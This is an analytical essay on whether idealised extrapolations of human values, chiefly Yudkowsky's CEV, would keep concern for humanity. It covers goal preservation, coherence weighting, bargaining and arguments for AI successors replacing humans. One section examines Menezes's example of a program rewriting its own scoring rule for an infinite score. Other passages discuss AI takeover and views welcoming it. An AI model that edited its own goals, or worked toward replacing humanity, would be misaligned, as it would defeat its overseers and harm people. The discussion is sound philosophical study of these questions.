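An agent that makes its decisions one at a time can end up with a worse outcome than necessary, even if its values stay the same. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button on two occasions, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red on this one too and get $5 instead of $10, although it wants the same thing both times. To prove that such agents trust themselves, Demski and colleagues have to assume that problems of this kind don't arise, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

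People rarely prove anything about their future selves. They rely on experience, as a father does when he leaves the family shop to a daughter who has run it well for ten years. The difficulty of trusting their future selves limits how certain people can be that their values will last, but it gives them no reason to stop wanting those values to last.

### Wanting to go on caring

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed desires about desires, such as an addict's desire to stop wanting a drug. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he argued that caring about something includes wanting to keep one's desire for it. Someone who wants an ice cream doesn't mind if the craving passes. But a woman who cares about her brother would be troubled to notice that she was losing interest in him, and she would try to stop that from happening.

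This differs from goal preservation. Suppose a mother expects her daughter to enjoy 100 units of flourishing. A stranger offers to find a devoted guardian who will raise the total to 110, if the mother takes a pill that ends her love. An agent that wanted only the daughter's flourishing would take the pill. Many mothers would refuse, and few of us would think they had miscalculated. We could describe the mother with a utility function that gives extra weight to her own love, but she would then value that love for itself as well as for what it does for her daughter.

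If people care about humanity in the way Frankfurt describes, they have a reason to keep caring even when someone else would do more for humans. This supports step 2 more directly than goal preservation does. It also fits Cohen's view that people can value something without being willing to exchange it for something better.

But people may not care about humanity in this way. They feel such attachment to their families, whereas the Americans in Coleman and colleagues' 2024 survey gave preventing extinction a low priority. Someone could be horrified at the thought of no longer loving her son but only mildly sorry to lose interest in the human race. People can also lose a feeling they want to keep, as when they fall out of love against their wishes.

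People would also be glad to lose some of their values. Commenters on *What is human morals and metamorals?* discussed whether they would give up their preference for their own group. One asked whether this meant eliminating special care for family, friends and lovers, or only wishing that everyone were more cosmopolitan. Someone who sees a preference for humans over other beings as loyalty to relatives will want to keep it, but someone who sees it as tribal hostility on a larger scale may not.

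Goal preservation is harder to apply to people, because their terminal and instrumental values are mixed. A doctor may want her patients to get well, and also like her salary and their gratitude. She probably can't say how much she would still care about them without the salary and gratitude. Goal preservation gives her a lasting reason to protect only what she values for its own sake. An instrumental value can also become terminal, as when someone joins a choir to make friends and ends up loving the music.

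People, too, often fail to meet the conditions Everitt and colleagues identified. A graduate who takes a job in a bank may not foresee that five years among bankers will change what he admires. He would then resemble the ignorant agent. Someone who keeps failing to become a novelist may persuade himself that he never much wanted to, and feel better for it, which is closer to the hedonistic agent. Neither decided to give up a value after weighing the loss. If such changes accumulated over many generations, a civilisation could lose a value that none of its members would have agreed to give up.

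### Would a clever agent simplify its goals?

Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that agents clever enough to edit their goals will make those goals trivially easy to satisfy. In his example, a program slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid to put them in order. It gets 100 points for succeeding and loses one point for each step, so if it starts two steps from the solution, it can score at most 98. But if it can also rewrite its scoring rule, it can give itself an infinite score without touching the tiles. Menezes concludes that this is always the best move, and that the program will then do nothing further. He argues that human designers can't prevent this, because a superintelligence would by definition find a way around any protection they devised.

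The argument depends on which rule the program uses to evaluate the rewrite. The rewrite scores infinity under the new rule, but the tiles are still out of order, so a one-step rewrite scores −1 under the original rule, which is much worse than 98. A program that judges by its original rule will solve the puzzle even though it could cheat, and it needs no safeguard against cheating. Menezes has described what Everitt and colleagues call a hedonistic agent. They agree that such agents would edit their goals, and they warn that designers could easily build one by accident. But Menezes is wrong to claim that every agent able to edit its goals would do so.

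His argument has less clear implications for posthumans who descend from us. Menezes does not predict that evolved creatures will become inert, because those that stopped trying to survive would die out. But he also holds that an evolved agent's implicit goal always reduces to persistence, and that in a superhuman agent this goal would override every other concern. If he is right, posthumans would value humans only as long as doing so helped the posthumans persist. However, evolution can favour creatures that persist without making persistence the only thing they want. People adopt unrelated children and risk their lives for strangers, and they do not seem to do so out of a mistaken belief that it will help them survive.

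### Do people value whatever happens to last?

A sceptic might say that people keep their values only because they call whatever has stayed the same their "values". Before reliable contraception, having sex and having children usually went together, and people seemed to value both. When people became able to separate them, many chose sex without children. Looking back, we may say that they kept their true values and dropped a side effect. But people asked beforehand would have given mixed answers, and some still think that a real value was lost. If we decide only afterwards which values were the true ones, it is unsurprising that people kept them, and this gives no assurance that our present values would survive if we became much more intelligent and could change ourselves at will.

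One reply is to imagine a shelf of pills, each of which would give you a different set of values. You understand exactly what each would lead you to do. One would make you want nothing but paperclips, and another would make you enjoy killing. You seem very unlikely to choose a pill whose values have almost nothing in common with your current ones. You would refuse it before anything changed, so a label that people apply afterwards cannot explain your choice. Something in you already counts against those pills, and it is reasonable to call that your values.

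This seems right, but you might well accept a pill that made you more patient or less jealous. The reply rules out only drastic changes that people understand in advance, and the sceptic can point out that values rarely change like that. Women who took the contraceptive pill were using a new ability to get something they already wanted, not trying to change what their society thought about children.

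Concern for humans could change in a similar way. People now get most of their company, help and admiration from other people, which is partly why they care about them. If machines supplied all this, people might see less of each other and gradually care less about each other, and their descendants might conclude that company was all anyone had ever valued. We can test that conclusion by asking people today whether they would take a pill that left them with plenty of company and no interest in other humans. If most would refuse, their descendants would be wrong about what they valued.

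## How extrapolation treats the value placed on humans

Asking people whether they would take a pill that ended their interest in other humans shows what they want given what they know now. Step 3 of the argument, that a correct extrapolation respects their concern for humans and their wish to keep it, is about what they would want if they knew much more. CEV is the best-known proposal for such an extrapolation, so it is a good place to look for ways the concern could be lost.

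In Yudkowsky's version, the AI gives its model of each person more knowledge and more time to think, brings it closer to the kind of person they want to be, and lets it mature alongside the models of everyone else.

### One person's wish

The extrapolation draws on the wishes of everyone alive, including small children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and people who would be glad to see humanity end. Some people value humans and want to go on valuing them, but not everyone contributes such a wish. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old baby has no plan to become a human adult. Only its genes and its parents steer it that way, so an AI that extrapolated the baby's mind alone might arrive at something very strange.

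The AI then adds knowledge to its model of Ruth. If she values humans because she thinks God made them in his image, and there is no God, she loses that reason. She probably has others, since people who lose their faith don't usually stop loving their families. She might also learn that octopuses or computer programs feel far more than she thought. She would then care about them too, without necessarily caring less about humans.

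Next, the model has time to consider more arguments, including the argument that favouring one's own species is a prejudice. It may find some of them persuasive.

It also learns more about itself. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Ruth might likewise discover that some of her concern for humans is really a fear of anything unfamiliar.

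Ruth's wish to go on caring helps here. Before working out Fred's volition, the AI has to ask whether Fred would want a given desire to count. A desire that Ruth endorses passes this test, even if she picked it up from her parents. Someone who would rather care about whatever turns out to deserve concern has not endorsed the desire in this way.

The models also influence one another, because Yudkowsky does not want to know what people would become in isolation. Other people could persuade Ruth to drop her concern, or she could persuade them to share it. He expects hatreds such as those between some Israelis and Palestinians to cancel out, because the two sides want opposite things, and the wishes of people who love everyone to add up. This stage should therefore strengthen goodwill towards humans, though goodwill that general might extend to humanity's successors too.

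Ruth's concern could also survive but lose much of its influence. Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far the AI should rely on an extrapolated wish. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person's current self. If the improved Ruth might easily end up either caring about humanity or not, her wish has a lot of spread, and the AI should give it little influence.

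### Wanting and advising

The AI could ask the improved Ruth what she wants or what the present Ruth should get.

Her answer to the first question might be of little use to the present Ruth. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that knowledge changes what people want for its own sake. It gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief but might, in other circumstances, have been a vegetarian mathematician, and argues that neither set of values is what he "really" wants. It adds that nobody would watch a film they already knew. A commenter replied that the improved self has to say what its slower, more ignorant predecessor should want, and that we can recommend a film without wishing to see it again.

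An AI could ask an improved Ruth what she wants for herself or what the present Ruth should get, and the choice could matter a great deal for humanity. An improved Ruth who thinks a million times faster might find human company unbearably dull, so if asked what she wants, she might leave humans out. If asked what the present Ruth should get, she has to take into account that Ruth has a husband, neighbours and a choir, and would be miserable without them. The philosopher Peter Railton chose the second question in *Facts and Values* (1986), where a person's good is what a fully informed version of him would want him to want. Yudkowsky's phrase "our wish if we knew more" could mean either, but he often imagines future selves warning present ones about things they would regret.

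Asking for advice does not protect Ruth's concern for humans, because an adviser who no longer cares about humans may think Ruth would be better off not caring either. Asking only what is good for Ruth is also a problem, because she wants humanity to continue after her death. An adviser could recommend plenty of human company for the rest of her life, followed by the end of humanity, and Ruth would never notice. To protect what she cares about, the AI would have to ask what should happen given her values, not only what would be good for her.

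### Sixty per cent against ten

The AI combines people's wishes by looking for what Yudkowsky calls coherence. Coherence increases as more people actively agree on a wish and as they back it with stronger feeling or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. In his illustration, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%.

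Suppose the proposal is to eliminate humanity and put happier beings in its place. Yudkowsky gives no formula, so the numbers for strength and clarity in this table are invented. Each side's weight is its share of the population multiplied by its strength and clarity.

| | Share of humanity | Strength (1 to 5) | Clarity (0 to 1) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 60% | 1 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Against | 10% | 5 | 1 | 50 |

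The other 30% don't mind either way. The proposal fails, so humanity survives even though most people vaguely favoured ending it. Arbital applies the same reasoning to animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

But the same arithmetic can favor eliminating humans. Suppose 60% have a muddled wish for humanity to continue and 10% passionately want it replaced. Elimination then wins by 50 to 30. These proportions are close to those in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, although the surveys do not show how strongly the few respondents who welcomed extinction felt about it, or what anyone would think after reflection.

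Yudkowsky's rule that stopping something takes less agreement than making it happen could save humanity in this case. Suppose the AI may do something drastic only if the weight in favour is three times the weight against. Eliminating humanity would then need a weight of 90 in favour, and it has only 50. In Yudkowsky's example, an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that already exist. Distance and spread in the extrapolation should weaken the case for doing something much faster than the case for preventing it.

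People who want humanity to end could try to exploit this by framing their wish as a prohibition, asking the AI only to stop anyone having children. Yudkowsky's scheme partly defends against this, because a prohibition requires more agreement the more of the future it rules out, and a ban on births rules out nearly every future that people expect. For the same reason, ruling out every future without humans would take a lot of agreement. The rule therefore protects people fairly well against an AI that might kill them, but is much less useful to anyone who wants the AI to guarantee that humanity lasts forever. Step 4 requires only the protection against elimination.

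Later in the same document, Yudkowsky worries that these rules would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt, and he reclassifies them as rules that people might choose to live under afterwards. A strong enough win might then rewrite the whole procedure. He also refuses to write a bill of rights into the procedure, because he thinks that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Extrapolated humanity might or might not add one itself. Concern for humans could therefore survive every earlier stage and disappear when the procedure replaces itself.

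Bargaining creates a further risk. Arbital discusses Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates with limited influence can spend most of it on the decisions they care about most. The outcome depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose a randomly chosen delegate would then become dictator, and 1% of delegates sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. If an ordinary dictator's world is worth 1 to the others and a hell is worth −100, the value they can expect without a deal is

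0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The others would do better with an empty universe, which is worth 0. The 1% could therefore demand human extinction in exchange for not risking hell, and they would have reason to accept. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this problem and agrees that nobody should start the bargaining from a random dictator.

### The order of arguments

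The model of Ruth may not give the same answer every time. Marcello, a commenter on LessWrong, objected to CEV by arguing that people's conclusions can depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, and even on their mood. If Ruth first reads that preferring one's own species is like preferring one's own race, she may dismiss any later defence of loyalty as an excuse. If she reads the defence of loyalty first, she may decide that the comparison with race leaves something out.

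One reply is that the improved Ruth would know about this effect. Most people dislike the idea that their values depend on an accident of timing, so she would keep reflecting until she reached values that didn't. This is plausible, but it works only if there is a single set of values for her to reach. A man who realises that he would have become a priest if he had read Augustine before Darwin may find this disturbing and still not know what to believe. Any further reflection also has to take place in some order, and that order could affect the values she reaches.

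In Yudkowsky's approach, the AI works out the different possibilities and leaves options open where they do not converge. If half of the orders lead Ruth to give up on humans and half do not, the AI gets no clear instruction from her model to eliminate anyone. Order dependence weakens the claim that her concern for humans would survive reflection as much as the claim that reflection would destroy it. However, an AI without clear instructions might not defend humans against other dangers.

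### Archimedes and the American

cousin_it's question about Archimedes, whether values have progressed since his time or merely drifted, raises a similar doubt about whole societies. If they have only drifted, more centuries of thought might lead nowhere in particular.

One reader answered that people use many of the same methods for moral questions as for factual ones, and that they have become far better at answering factual ones. The reader proposed dropping any value that people hold only because of historical accident and status quo bias, if a society without that value would reject it after hearing it explained. cousin_it objected that this standard would discard every value not directly linked to reproduction, and perhaps those as well. Concern for humanity as a whole might also fail the test. People who cared only about their own village could well find it bizarre, but that hardly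 seems a reason to give it up.

Another reader pointed out that people have come to include more and more groups in their moral concern, especially since the Enlightenment, which does not look like random drift. But values can change in so many ways that even random changes would produce some trend that people could afterwards pick out and describe in flattering terms. A third reader suggested that people might extend concern to others once they have enough for themselves. The trend would then be real, but it would be due more to wealth than to wisdom, and a long famine might reverse it.

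None of these replies shows that values have progressed. Extrapolation could still work if it led Archimedes and the American to the same values, ones that neither holds yet. But one sceptic asked why anyone would need Archimedes, a brain-damaged murderer and a chimpanzee as inputs if they all led to similar results. An extrapolation that brings an ancient Greek and a modern American to the same values has to change much of what each of them started with, and that could include their concern for humanity.

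Defenders answer that the common result comes from features that all human brains share and chimpanzee brains lack. These features probably include love of family and friends. Concern for the whole species is more doubtful, especially if adults acquire much of their preference for humans from society, as Wilks and colleagues suspect.

### An adviser the size of a galaxy

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) questions whether any one way of idealising a person has special authority. He imagines a fully informed version of himself, which might need a galaxy-sized brain. This "galaxy Joe" shows him its ideal world, in which tiny mirrored machines bounce light around in intricate patterns and compute something humans have no concept for. The machines are probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing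 the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

Someone who believes in moral facts could say that galaxy Joe is right if he has perceived them correctly. But Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would value. On this view, no further fact can settle the disagreement, so how the idealisation works matters a great deal.

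One way to extrapolate people's values is to imagine them with full information, whatever their own attitudes. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would regard this change as brainwashing before reading the novel and as insight afterwards. If full information includes having read the novel, the altruist's idealised self is an egoist. Another book might similarly remove Ruth's concern for humans.

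Ruth's present attitudes may not determine how to idealise her, because she has probably never thought about it, and if she has, her opinions may conflict. We also can't use her idealised self's preferences to decide, because we would already need to know how to idealise her to find out what they are.

Yudkowsky also sees that it is circular to define wisdom as whatever we would call wisdom if we were wiser. He suggests asking what definition of wisdom a person would choose if she knew more and thought faster, then asking the resulting person the same question, and so on. This avoids the circularity, but the result may depend on the first step, which somebody has to choose.

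Carlsmith concludes that we cannot forever try to approximate the people we would become under ideal conditions, and that we have to create ourselves, often here and now. If he is right, Ruth may listen to her idealised self and still decide in favour of humans. This gives her more freedom to keep her concern for them, but it casts doubt on step 3, which assumes that there is a correct extrapolation for an agent to act on. Yudkowsky's discount for distance would at least give galaxy Joe little power to order mirrors in place of people, since nobody alive could understand why, but somebody has to choose to apply that discount too.

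### Can we define "correct" without assuming the answer?

If we define a correct extrapolation as one that preserves concern for humans, step 3 is true but useless. We can avoid this by defining correct extrapolation through a method that does not mention humans, such as adding true beliefs, considering more arguments and improving self-knowledge. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to find out. Similarly, people who disagree about whether reflection would favour humans could agree on a method before knowing the result.

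Arbital suggests that if an extrapolation found no coherent wish to avoid being eaten by a machine that makes paperclips, we should suspect that we had chosen a silly way to extrapolate. This seems reasonable, just as we would conclude that a new thermometer was faulty if it showed boiling water at 20 degrees. But anyone who tests a method by whether humans survive cannot then cite its results as independent evidence that reflection favours their survival.

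Yudkowsky was aware of this temptation. If the first definition of CEV gave a bad result, he would allow the programmers about three attempts, but thought they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen. Arbital proposes a further check, in which the AI would separately extrapolate the wishes of the people who helped build it and let them accept or reject the result for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the extrapolation without those parts of people that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors rejected this result too, the AI would shut down. Such checks might prevent a catastrophe, but if humanity survived because of a veto, its survival would not be evidence of where reflection leads.

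We can define "correct" without assuming the answer if we accept that many methods will meet the definition. These methods will differ in the order of the arguments, how far they extrapolate and the question put to the idealised self. We can count a wish as part of the correct extrapolation only if nearly all of them produce it. Elimination would then follow only if nearly all of them led to it, even though most of the people they start from care about humans. That seems unlikely, and step 4 claims only that elimination is not inevitable.

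This definition also weakens step 3. Perhaps almost no method would preserve the concern for humans either, and the correct extrapolation would then contain no instruction about humanity. If it still contained a clear wish to reduce suffering, an agent might act on that wish even if doing so harmed humanity.

### Adding animals, machines and posthumans

CEV extrapolates the values of living humans only. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes extrapolating the values of all sentient beings, meaning all those that can have good or bad experiences. This would include animals, future digital minds and any posthumans who can feel.

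Moret compares CEV with a version that extrapolates the values of only men, or only the head of the company that builds the AI. On reflection, that person might want to treat everyone fairly, but the rest of us would not want to depend on it. CEV makes animals depend on humans in the same way, which factory farming suggests is risky. Arbital's defence is that animals may not matter morally, and that if they do, humans would choose to include them after reflection. Moret replies that a non-negligible chance of sentience is reason enough to include a being from the start.

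Future beings need a special rule because an AI that tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after its action could create vast numbers of minds that are very easy to satisfy. If it created 792 billion digital minds that each want a light left on, the 8 billion humans would make up 1% of the total. Under Moret's rule, the AI acts at each moment on the wishes of those who then exist, and newcomers count only once they exist. The existing beings would foresee that the 792 billion would reduce their influence and would not want the AI to create them.

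Ruth's concern for humans would now have to compete with the wishes of beings that never shared it. An extrapolated cow might object strongly to farming, but people could satisfy it by giving up farming. Humans would still have a strong, clear wish not to die. That should prevent a massacre if stopping something still takes less agreement than ordering it. Arbital raises the concern that extrapolated animals might want to rule over other, suffering animals. Moret thinks the victims' wish to escape their suffering would outweigh such preferences. This reply does not cover a painless end to humanity, because nobody would be suffering.

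Gradual replacement is harder to prevent in Moret's version because it gives a say to posthumans as soon as they exist but not to humans who are never born. If humans allowed a large generation of posthumans to exist, those posthumans could outweigh them in the next decision. Arbital's version doesn't give posthumans an automatic say.

Moret also answers an objection by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that CEV itself would replace humanity. Present humanity would not accept the values of its extrapolated version, Yampolskiy says, so the AI would have to replace people or rewire them. Moret points out that the AI would alter its models of people, not the people themselves. If the AI then concluded from these models that it should enhance people, a gradual change that kept their memories, relationships and many of their desires could preserve their identity. This refutes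 the claim that extrapolation is itself replacement, but the AI could still conclude from the improved models that humanity should be replaced. Moret considers this implausible, because nobody seriously defends killing all sentient beings to make room for new ones. However, Shiller's proposal that humanity make way for happier artificial successors would not require killing anyone, since people could simply not have children.

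Moret is not certain that anyone should try to build the sentientist version. An AI designed to care about digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and fail to recognise that they were suffering. People who wanted a human-only version might also resist, and the backlash could leave animals and digital minds worse off than if nobody had tried to include them.

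## Whether reflection would undermine the preference for humans

The improved Ruth would have to consider arguments for giving up her preference for humans. Philosophers have worked out several of these, and some people who know them well have accepted the conclusion. If the arguments would persuade almost anyone who reasoned carefully, extrapolating ordinary human values could lead to discarding humans. This danger is separate from that of successors who never cared about humans.

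### Counting only welfare

The impartiality argument runs as follows.

1. All that matters morally is how much welfare there is, no matter who has it.
2. Some possible successors would have more welfare than humans could have with the same resources.
3. So the world would be better if these successors replaced humans.
4. People who reflect well prefer the better world.
5. So people who reflect well would accept replacement.

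Premise 1 combines two ideas. One is that welfare counts equally whoever has it, so an artificial mind's headache matters as much as an equally bad human one. The other is that nothing except welfare counts. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, for example because she thinks everybody has a right not to be killed. She would then be impartial in protecting both humans and artificial minds. The argument depends on both ideas, and few people hold the second.

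AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* objects that this kind of impartiality makes it hard to defend parents who care more for their own children than for strangers. Utilitarians can answer that children do best when particular adults look after them, so an impartial theory can support parents favoring their own children. But on this view, a mother should take a pill that ends her love for her child whenever a devoted guardian would make the child better off, and many mothers would refuse.

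Giving human welfare extra weight protects humans only a little. Suppose the same land and energy could support either a human with 10 units of welfare or a successor with 12. If Ruth multiplies human welfare by 1.5, the human scores 15 and she keeps the human. But she would still replace the human with a successor that had 16 units. Nobody knows how happy an artificial mind could be, so weighting human welfare this way may only postpone replacement.

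### People who accept successors

Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, is the best-known person reported to have sided with digital minds. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a Business Insider report that Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 because Musk preferred humans to future digital life forms. Musk reportedly replied that he was indeed pro-human. The post also quotes a website promoting effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Neither remark amounts to a claim that humans should die out, and neither comes with much of an argument.

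Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about the future of intelligence, thinks the goal of building a superhuman AI should be to create a "worthy successor". By this he means a mind so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future in place of humanity.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI policy from a broadly utilitarian standpoint, comes close to the conclusion but does not fully accept it. He thinks that future AIs will probably have interests that matter morally, and that discounting those interests because the AIs run on silicon is a bias. But he says that human extinction would be a devastating tragedy, and that he does not want an AI to replace him or anyone else by force. He does not think extinction would destroy nearly all of the future's potential value, however, because an AI civilisation might create as much value as a human one. He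 is therefore less willing than many others to delay AI for safety, especially since a delay would also postpone medical advances that could save people now alive.

The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu has written that people might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested decades ago that replacing humans with artificial successors could be desirable. So some intelligent people who have thought about these arguments for a long time find them persuasive. It is harder to say whether most people would, because those who spend years on the subject may have found the conclusion attractive from the start.

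### Successors without experiences

The impartiality argument also depends on the successors having welfare, and an AI that destroyed humanity might have none. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose preparing artificial successors in case a pandemic or runaway climate change ends humanity. They consider extinction tragic, but they also suggest that a superintelligence that had itself wiped out humanity might be a reasonably satisfactory successor.

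Alexandre Erler disagrees in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024). In the usual scenarios, a powerful AI with no conscious experience pursues a goal people gave it in a way they never intended. It might give everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. Its designers would have built it as a tool, so there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor.

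Erler also considers whether unconscious successors could have good lives. Some philosophers think that knowledge, achievement and friendship are good for us apart from how they feel, in which case a machine that felt nothing might still have some of the goods of human life. Erler thinks few of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, playing superb chess or writing a great novel without being aware of any of it. He sees just as little value in a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that make endless progress in science and culture with no one conscious of it.

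Erler grants that conscious machines that had inherited our better qualities would be a different matter. If individual people could survive by becoming such machines, humanity might disappear without anybody dying. His reply therefore counts against a successor that takes over by accident, but not against one that people have designed carefully.

The Astral Codex Ten post similarly would accept AIs more readily if they were conscious, existed as separate individuals and cared about art and philosophy. But AIs might not have these traits. A machine that wanted only paperclips would study physics, because physics helps to make paperclips, but it would have no use for music. According to the post, making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate. Even Faggella's readers therefore have good reason to oppose most of the ways an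 AI might actually take over.

### The comparison with race

The arbitrariness argument makes no claim about how happy successors would be.

1. It is a prejudice to favour some beings over others because of a feature with no moral relevance, such as race.
2. Species membership has no more moral relevance than race.
3. So it is a prejudice to favour humans because they are human.
4. People who reflect well give up their prejudices.
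5. So people who reflect well would stop favouring humans.

Peter Singer made this comparison famous in his work on animals, and critics of the preference for humans call it speciesism. Someone who accepts this criticism and stops favouring humans has one fewer objection to replacing them, but no new reason to do it.

Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, which Grau (2016) explains and supports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* Finneron-Burns takes her distinction between what matters to us and what matters to the cosmos from Williams. He denied that the universe has a point of view, and thought his opponents were the ones mistaken about the cosmos. The University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, an announcement of a lecture he gave on the subject, quotes his charge that their view involves an attempt to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

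Williams's argument for this charge starts with the demand to justify the preference for humans. If we say that humans matter more because they have language and culture, he asks why these are better than the amazing things insects do. It is hard to answer without saying that we happen to value them. But his opponents face the same difficulty. Most of them hold that being a person is what matters, and they define a person by properties such as sentience, rationality or the ability to act morally. If these properties matter because we care about them, then being human can matter for the same reason. If they matter whether or not we care about them, his opponents seem to believe that the universe itself endorses their values.

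Savulescu replies that there is nothing mystical about the badness of pain, and that it gives everyone a reason to relieve pain, whatever they feel. Williams rejected such reasons. He thought a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from what she already cares about could lead her to do it. Grau adds that even if Savulescu is right about pain, everyone could equally have a reason to care about humanity, whatever they feel.

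Hettinger, in course notes titled *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, asks why criticizing the preference for humans should require a cosmic point of view. A person who says that humans are not more important is also speaking as a human. Hettinger thinks ethics can naturally start from the badness of suffering, but not from the superiority of humans. Many people would probably agree that the badness of suffering is more obvious. But someone who starts there may go on to care about other things too, so this does not show that she has to give up her attachment to humans.

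Williams also made a less convincing argument about the impartial observer utilitarians often imagine, who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He claimed that such an observer would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu objected that the observer would feel the world's happiness too. Grau answers that no amount of happiness would console a sane being who felt all that pain. That may be true, but a fair judge does not have to feel everything she weighs, just as an official can decide which of two famines is worse without starving.

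### Could a racist say the same?

Williams has to explain why a racist could not defend himself in the same way, by saying that his own race is simply more important to him. He points out that racists usually either discriminate without giving reasons or invent false ones, such as differences in intelligence. People who favour humans mostly do neither. They openly treat "it's a human being" as a reason, without trying to support it further. Savulescu objects that racism could work like this too. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams admitted this did not prove the preference for humans innocent. A racist who openly gave race as his reason would still be a racist, so this difference does little to defend the preference for humans.

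Williams noticed another difference between racism and the preference for humans, which may matter more. Oppressed groups of people eventually speak for themselves and demand to know why others treat them as inferior, but other animals never will. This makes the preference for humans more stable than racism, as long as humans are compared only with other animals. Posthumans and artificial minds, however, could ask why they counted for less. Telling them "you are not one of us" would sound much more like the answers once given to oppressed groups, which people have learned to be ashamed of.

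Savulescu also argues that species is an arbitrary category, defined by chromosomes and the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind, so he infers that species does not matter to us. Grau concludes instead that when people care about human beings, they rely on a concept much older than genetics, which would include the silicon people too. This defends Williams against the charge of caring about chromosomes, but it also makes the boundary of humanity less clear. If silicon people count as human because they have always lived among us, some posthumans might come to count as human too, and loyalty to humans would then be no reason to object to them.

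Shelly Kagan has argued that a person can give human interests more weight without being prejudiced, and *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, a paper in the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, offers a new argument for the same conclusion. Kagan suggests that defenders of the preference can appeal to their moral intuitions, as Singer's supporters appeal to theirs. This does not establish that humans matter more, because a belief can be free of prejudice and still be false. But if Kagan is right, the arbitrariness argument cannot show that careful people would drop the preference because it is a prejudice.

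### Visitors who are better than us

Williams imagined aliens who are cleverer and morally better than humans, and who conclude that the universe would be better without our prejudices, or without us. He suspected that people who care only about personhood would collaborate with the aliens, because they could never be sure that their wish to resist was not just another prejudice. He thought that anyone who resisted would be acting out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might defend its culture against a power that wanted to absorb it. Williams knew that such loyalties have produced lies and violence, but he still thought that, although there are many things to loathe about human beings, "their sense of their ethical identity as a species is not one of them".

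Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find no alternative to removing humanity. But he argued that if this were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should set our species instinct aside. Savulescu answered that people could resist out of self-interest, even if morality required them to give in. Grau points out that this avoids the question of whether resisting could be morally justified.

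People can also object to the aliens by appealing to rights. The Astral Codex Ten post describes a fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and remarks that such aliens are not as superior as they think. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) makes a similar point about experiments on humans. If humans can invent a rule against interfering with less developed civilisations, as they have in science fiction, then wiser and more moral aliens should be able to reach the same conclusion. This objection requires no special loyalty to humans, because it would protect any peaceful species. A person of ordinary views can also accept it more easily than Singer's answer or Williams's.

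But rights protect people mainly against force. According to the post, replacement by AIs would be most acceptable if they did not impose it. In another version of Williams's story, the aliens kill nobody and painlessly remove our prejudices, along with some of our cultural peculiarities. Grau complains that Savulescu hardly discusses this case and seems to find it harmless. Extrapolating people's volition might lead to something closer to this case than to an invasion, since a wiser Ruth might well want to cure the present Ruth of her attachments.

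### Preferring one's own kind

*Why I am not a successionist*, an essay from an online discussion of AI, defends the preference for humans without a theory of what makes lives valuable. It concedes that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. Its author simply prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family, and she would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She would understand someone who thought extinction inevitable and wanted to leave something behind, but she objects to the claim that people should choose extinction.

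A preference like this makes no claim about which beings are objectively better, so it doesn't compete with the impartiality argument on that question. In the discussion below the essay, the author says she doesn't expect other people to prefer her family to theirs. They only need to share her interest in being allowed to prefer their own. That shared interest gives billions of people with different attachments a reason to cooperate in keeping humanity going, but it doesn't give an impartial outsider a reason to agree with them.

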